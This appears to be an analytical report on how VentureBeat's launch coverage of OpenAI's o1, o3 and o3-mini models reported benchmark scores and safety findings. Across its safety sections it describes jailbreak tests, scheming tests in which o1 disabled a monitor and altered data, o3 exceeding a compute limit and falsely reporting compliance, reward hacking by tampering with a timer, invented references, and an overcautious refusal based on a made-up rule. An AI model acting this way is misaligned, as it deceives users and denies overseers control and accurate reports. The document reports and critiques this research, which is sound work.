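ARC Prize could not give a reliable score for the high setting. The model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but the puzzles it finished first tended to be easier. Even at the medium setting, it failed to answer seven puzzles, which ARC Prize marked as wrong.

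The released o3 was still well ahead of o1, so the December result pointed to a real improvement. But a customer who remembered "surpasses 85%" would have expected a model much better at these puzzles. OpenAI had changed the model, the training and the computing power together, so the lower scores can't show how much the practice puzzles had contributed.

The released o3 scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at its low setting and 2.9% at medium. Chollet's prediction of under 30% was for the test version of o3 using heavy computing power, so these results don't test it directly, but they support his broader point that the model could still fail at simple-looking puzzles.

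### ARC-AGI scores in late 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the results announced on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

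ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the fixed grids with small interactive games. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 then scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

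The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The alternative also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI argued for those two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The choice of setup can change which model scores highest. In December, Faisal listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with the alternative setup but 70.3% with the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

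## What the articles said about safety

VentureBeat mentioned safety in all five of its launch articles, but only the April 2025 article on o3 and o4-mini gave a risk rating. OpenAI assigns these ratings under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which models to release. In 2024, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safety measures in place.

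### September 2024: the jailbreak score and the system card

Franzen's article on o1-preview had a short section on safety. He reported that the model scored 84 and GPT-4o scored 22 on one of OpenAI's hardest jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. He also wrote that OpenAI had agreed to give the US and UK AI safety institutes early access to a research version of o1, and that a board committee oversaw the company's safety work.

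The test was probably StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark. OpenAI's launch-day system card (2024) reported an especially large improvement on it. The benchmark applies known jailbreak techniques to each forbidden request, and OpenAI's score counts only the most effective tenth of those techniques. A score of 84 is therefore a strong result, but only against previously published attacks.

The same card reported a less flattering result from outside testers, who used software to repeatedly reword requests the models had refused, looking for a version they would accept. o1-preview resisted these attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-4o, so the test didn't show whether the new models were better or worse than the old one. Still, a company planning to offer o1-mini to the public needed to know that a persistent attacker would usually succeed.

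Franzen also left out the risk rating. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had rated both models medium risk overall: medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for autonomy and cybersecurity. The group found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not think they would enable non-experts to reproduce one, because the work also requires laboratory skills. The Decoder put the rating in its headline, *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*.

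The articles also left out the evidence of deception, some of which came from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had GPT-4o read o1-preview's chains of thought and answers for about 100,000 artificial prompts, and GPT-4o flagged 0.8% of the responses as deceptive. In roughly half of those, the chain of thought contained evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong. Most of these cases involved requests for sources. When a user asked for more references about brownies, for example, o1-preview noted that it could not look up web addresses and then listed plausible fake ones. OpenAI found no case in which the model had tried to deceive a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request. People who asked for references probably ran into the problem much more often than the overall rate suggests.

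Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave o1-preview a goal, such as maximising economic growth, and strongly nudged the model to pursue it. The model then found a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In one version of the test, the model learned that the developers would deploy it only if it did what they wanted. In the other, they had already deployed it with little oversight. o1-preview sometimes complied with the developers' wishes during testing and wrote in its chain of thought that this would let it pursue the goal Apollo had given it later. Apollo concluded that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, but judged it incapable of causing a catastrophe that way.

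METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, had access to o1-preview for only six days before its evaluation ended. The model did no better in its tests than the best public model, but METR could not confidently say how capable it might be with more work on the surrounding software.

### 5 December 2024: the full o1

VentureBeat's article on the full o1 had one sentence about safety. It listed "safety enhancements" among OpenAI's updates and supported this with three-month-old jailbreaking test scores of 84 for o1-preview and 22 for GPT-4o. These September scores didn't cover the full o1.

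In its revised system card, OpenAI (2024) kept the overall rating at medium and said that its monitor had flagged 0.17% of o1's responses as deceptive, down from 0.8% for o1-preview. The most common problem was now made-up rules. In one case, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university applicant on the grounds that it would be cheating.

The revised card also gave rates for Apollo's tests, whereas the September card had said only that o1-preview "sometimes" behaved deceptively. When Apollo strongly nudged o1 towards a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes, the model tried to switch off what it believed was a monitoring system in 5% of cases. It secretly altered data to favour its own goal in 19% of cases, compared with 26% for o1-preview and none for GPT-4o. Without the nudging, o1 still altered the data in 6% of cases. Apollo designed these situations to make scheming the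 best strategy, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would see it.

The new jailbreak results were mixed. Testers who compared anonymous answers from o1 and GPT-4o judged o1 safer about 60% of the time and GPT-4o safer 28%. But in a public jailbreaking contest run by the security company Gray Swan, 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1 giving longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals. A reader who saw only "84 compared to 22" would not have expected o1 to do worse than GPT-4o on any jailbreak test.

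OpenAI has edited the web version of this card since its release. The introduction now mentions deliberative alignment, but the introduction to the PDF dated 5 December does not (OpenAI, 2024). The deception figures were available to reporters at the time, however, as The Decoder included them in its article on the launch.

Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, also complained that OpenAI had largely tested a model other than the one it released. According to the web version, OpenAI ran its refusal and deception tests on the released model, but the outside testing and the risk ratings used a near-final version. OpenAI considered the differences too small to affect those results. The complaint therefore applies to Apollo's rates but not to the 0.17%.

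### How deliberative alignment works

On 20 December, alongside the o3 announcement, OpenAI published its research on deliberative alignment, which it had already used on the o-series models. Older methods of safety training use written rules to decide which example answers are good, then train the model on those examples without teaching it the rules, so it has to infer them.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

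1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model a set of prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and the model writes chains of thought that refer to those rules. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts.
3. It trains the model on the remaining examples. Since the rules are no longer in the prompt, the model learns to recall them and reason about them unaided.
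4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning, with the second model scoring the answers against the rules.

OpenAI illustrated the result with an example in which a user asked how to hide payments from the police. The user wrote the request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, identified the trick and checked the request against OpenAI's policy, and it then refused.

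OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. Those two aims usually conflict, since a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. According to the system card, the share of safe answers to a difficult set of harmful requests rose from 71% with GPT-4o to 92% with o1. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the share answered rose only from 92% to 94%.

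In a test using requests that combined text and images, o1 refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, answering 96% of them compared with 48%. It was slightly less safe on harmful requests, giving safe answers to 96% compared with GPT-4o's 99%.

VentureBeat's summary in *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* was mostly accurate. It explained that the model recalls the rules while answering, and it correctly distinguished the method from older ones. It described the paper as "non peer-reviewed", though the article had given no such caution about o3's benchmark scores a few paragraphs earlier. The summary gave no figures for the results and did not mention the reinforcement learning. It also linked the method to making AI systems "more interpretable", whereas OpenAI had used "interpretable" to describe the written rules.

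The most useful part of the article covered the early access programme for safety researchers, who could act on the information the same day. VentureBeat explained that OpenAI wanted them to build new evaluations and produce controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and warned that o3 itself would not be available to them for several weeks.

### How well the method has held up

Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method worked well against jailbreaks, but pointed out that OpenAI had tested it with attacks designed for models without it, and that new attacks might target the chain of thought directly. He was more worried that the method, which teaches a model to obey a content policy, would prevent deception only where deception broke a written rule. He also feared that a model judging its own outputs during training could reinforce any mistakes it started with.

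Apollo's findings support the first of those worries. OpenAI had used deliberative alignment on o1, and o1 still schemed in Apollo's tests.

OpenAI and Apollo later tried to close that gap by giving o3 and o4-mini a different set of rules, written specifically to prevent scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how they measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, according to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*.

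That is a large drop, but Apollo Research (2025) cautioned that models were getting better at recognising when someone was testing them. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought…* reported that this awareness lowered the rate of scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes nobody is testing it.

Research on smaller models suggests another limit. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six open models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The trained models kept some of their earlier unsafe behaviour. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time, so the models had learned the safe response but did not give it reliably. By choosing the answer that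 least resembled the original model's behaviour, Pathmanathan and Huang cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. These results may not carry over to o1 or o3, because the largest model they trained had 14 billion parameters and learned from another model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI's models learn from their own.

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that when researchers made ordinary models reason longer, safety fell under every attack tested. OpenAI found the opposite with o1, which became somewhat safer when it reasoned longer. The 2026 experiments did not use OpenAI's training method, so the most likely explanation is that extra reasoning helps only if the model has been trained to use it to consider safety rules.

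### January 2025: o3-mini's autonomy rating

VentureBeat took benchmark scores from the o3-mini system card for *OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model arrives to counter DeepSeek*. It did not report the statement on the card's first page that o3-mini was OpenAI's first model to reach medium risk for autonomy, because it had become better at coding and research engineering (OpenAI, 2025). The omission concerned the coding skills that VentureBeat was recommending to developers. The medium rating did not prevent the release. For a high rating, OpenAI required a model to be capable of real machine-learning research that could help an AI system improve itself, and o3-mini was still poor at this.

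The article's safety passage explained deliberative alignment less well than VentureBeat had in December. It said the model would come up with "its own ways" of preventing harm, but OpenAI trains the model to apply the company's rules and scores it on how well it does so.

VentureBeat also relayed OpenAI's statement that o3-mini handled jailbreaks better than GPT-4o. This was true on StrongREJECT, where o3-mini scored 73% to an updated GPT-4o's 37%. On OpenAI's other three jailbreak tests, the two models had identical scores, all between 97% and 100%. OpenAI's system card gives little support to the article's claim that o3-mini could be "less censorious". Both o3-mini and GPT-4o answered 88% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, while the older o1-mini answered 95%.

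VentureBeat cited a Wired report that DeepSeek's R1 had failed to block any of the 50 jailbreak prompts security researchers tested it with. VentureBeat suggested that o3-mini might be the better choice where safety mattered most. That was a reasonable guess, but the article gave no result for o3-mini on the same prompts.

### April 2025: o3 and the "High" threshold

Nuñez was the first of VentureBeat's launch reporters to include a Preparedness Framework result. He wrote that o3 and o4-mini remained below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks. This matches the system card OpenAI (2025) released the same day.

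OpenAI had just changed the framework, so the new result is hard to compare with the old ones. It no longer tracked persuasion as a category, and it had replaced autonomy with self-improvement.

| Model | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | Autonomy or self-improvement | Persuasion | In VentureBeat's launch article? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | medium | low | low | medium | no |
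| o1 | medium | low | low | medium | no |
| o3-mini | medium | low | medium | medium | no |
| o3 and o4-mini | below High | below High | below High | not tracked | yes |

"Below High" also covers a wide range of capability. OpenAI warned in the card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each, whereas o1 had solved 13%. The security firm Pattern Labs found that o3 solved none of its four hardest challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Nuñez's sentence was correct, but it left out how close the models were to the threshold in biology.

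He also left out the outside evaluators. METR found that o3 tried to cheat, a behaviour known as reward hacking, in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. On a task to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. METR found such cases by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read o3's outputs (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Both methods raised many false alarms, so people had to check the results.

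METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time…* quotes METR as saying it had tested the model for a short time and with simple software. METR expected that more effort would get higher performance from the model.

Apollo found less scheming in o3 and o4-mini than in o1, though some of its examples resembled ordinary office work. In one, the model was given 100 credits of computing power for an urgent job and told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and used it anyway.

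The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* covered both evaluators' findings and OpenAI's rating. Its headline overstates the evidence, because o3 schemed less than o1, and it attached the false explanation about the credits to the story about the tool as well. Still, it informed readers that an agent built on o3 might misreport its own work. Nuñez left this out, although he had praised o3's ability to carry out long tasks without supervision.

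The articles' most important omission for practical use was how often o3 made up facts. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 gave false information 33% of the time, about twice o1's 16%. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. Nuñez reported OpenAI's claim that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult tasks. Both figures can be true, but a business that wanted to use o3 to research clients or job applicants also needed the PersonQA figure.

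### Was there room for more?

VentureBeat's reporters were writing short product stories for business readers, and four of the five articles had a separate passage on safety. There are also arguments for leaving some findings out. A medium rating did not stop a release or restrict what customers could do, and "medium risk for biological threats" sounds alarming without an explanation. Apollo's percentages are even easier to misread because they come from situations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

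Lack of space is a weaker excuse. The Decoder's article on the full o1 was also a product story, with the same subscription prices, benchmark results and research grants as VentureBeat's, yet it included three paragraphs on deception. Technology buyers would also have wanted to know some of the missing findings, such as the invented references and the false report about computing credits. Franzen would have needed only about the space he gave to quantum optics to report that OpenAI rated both models medium risk, the highest level at which it would release them.
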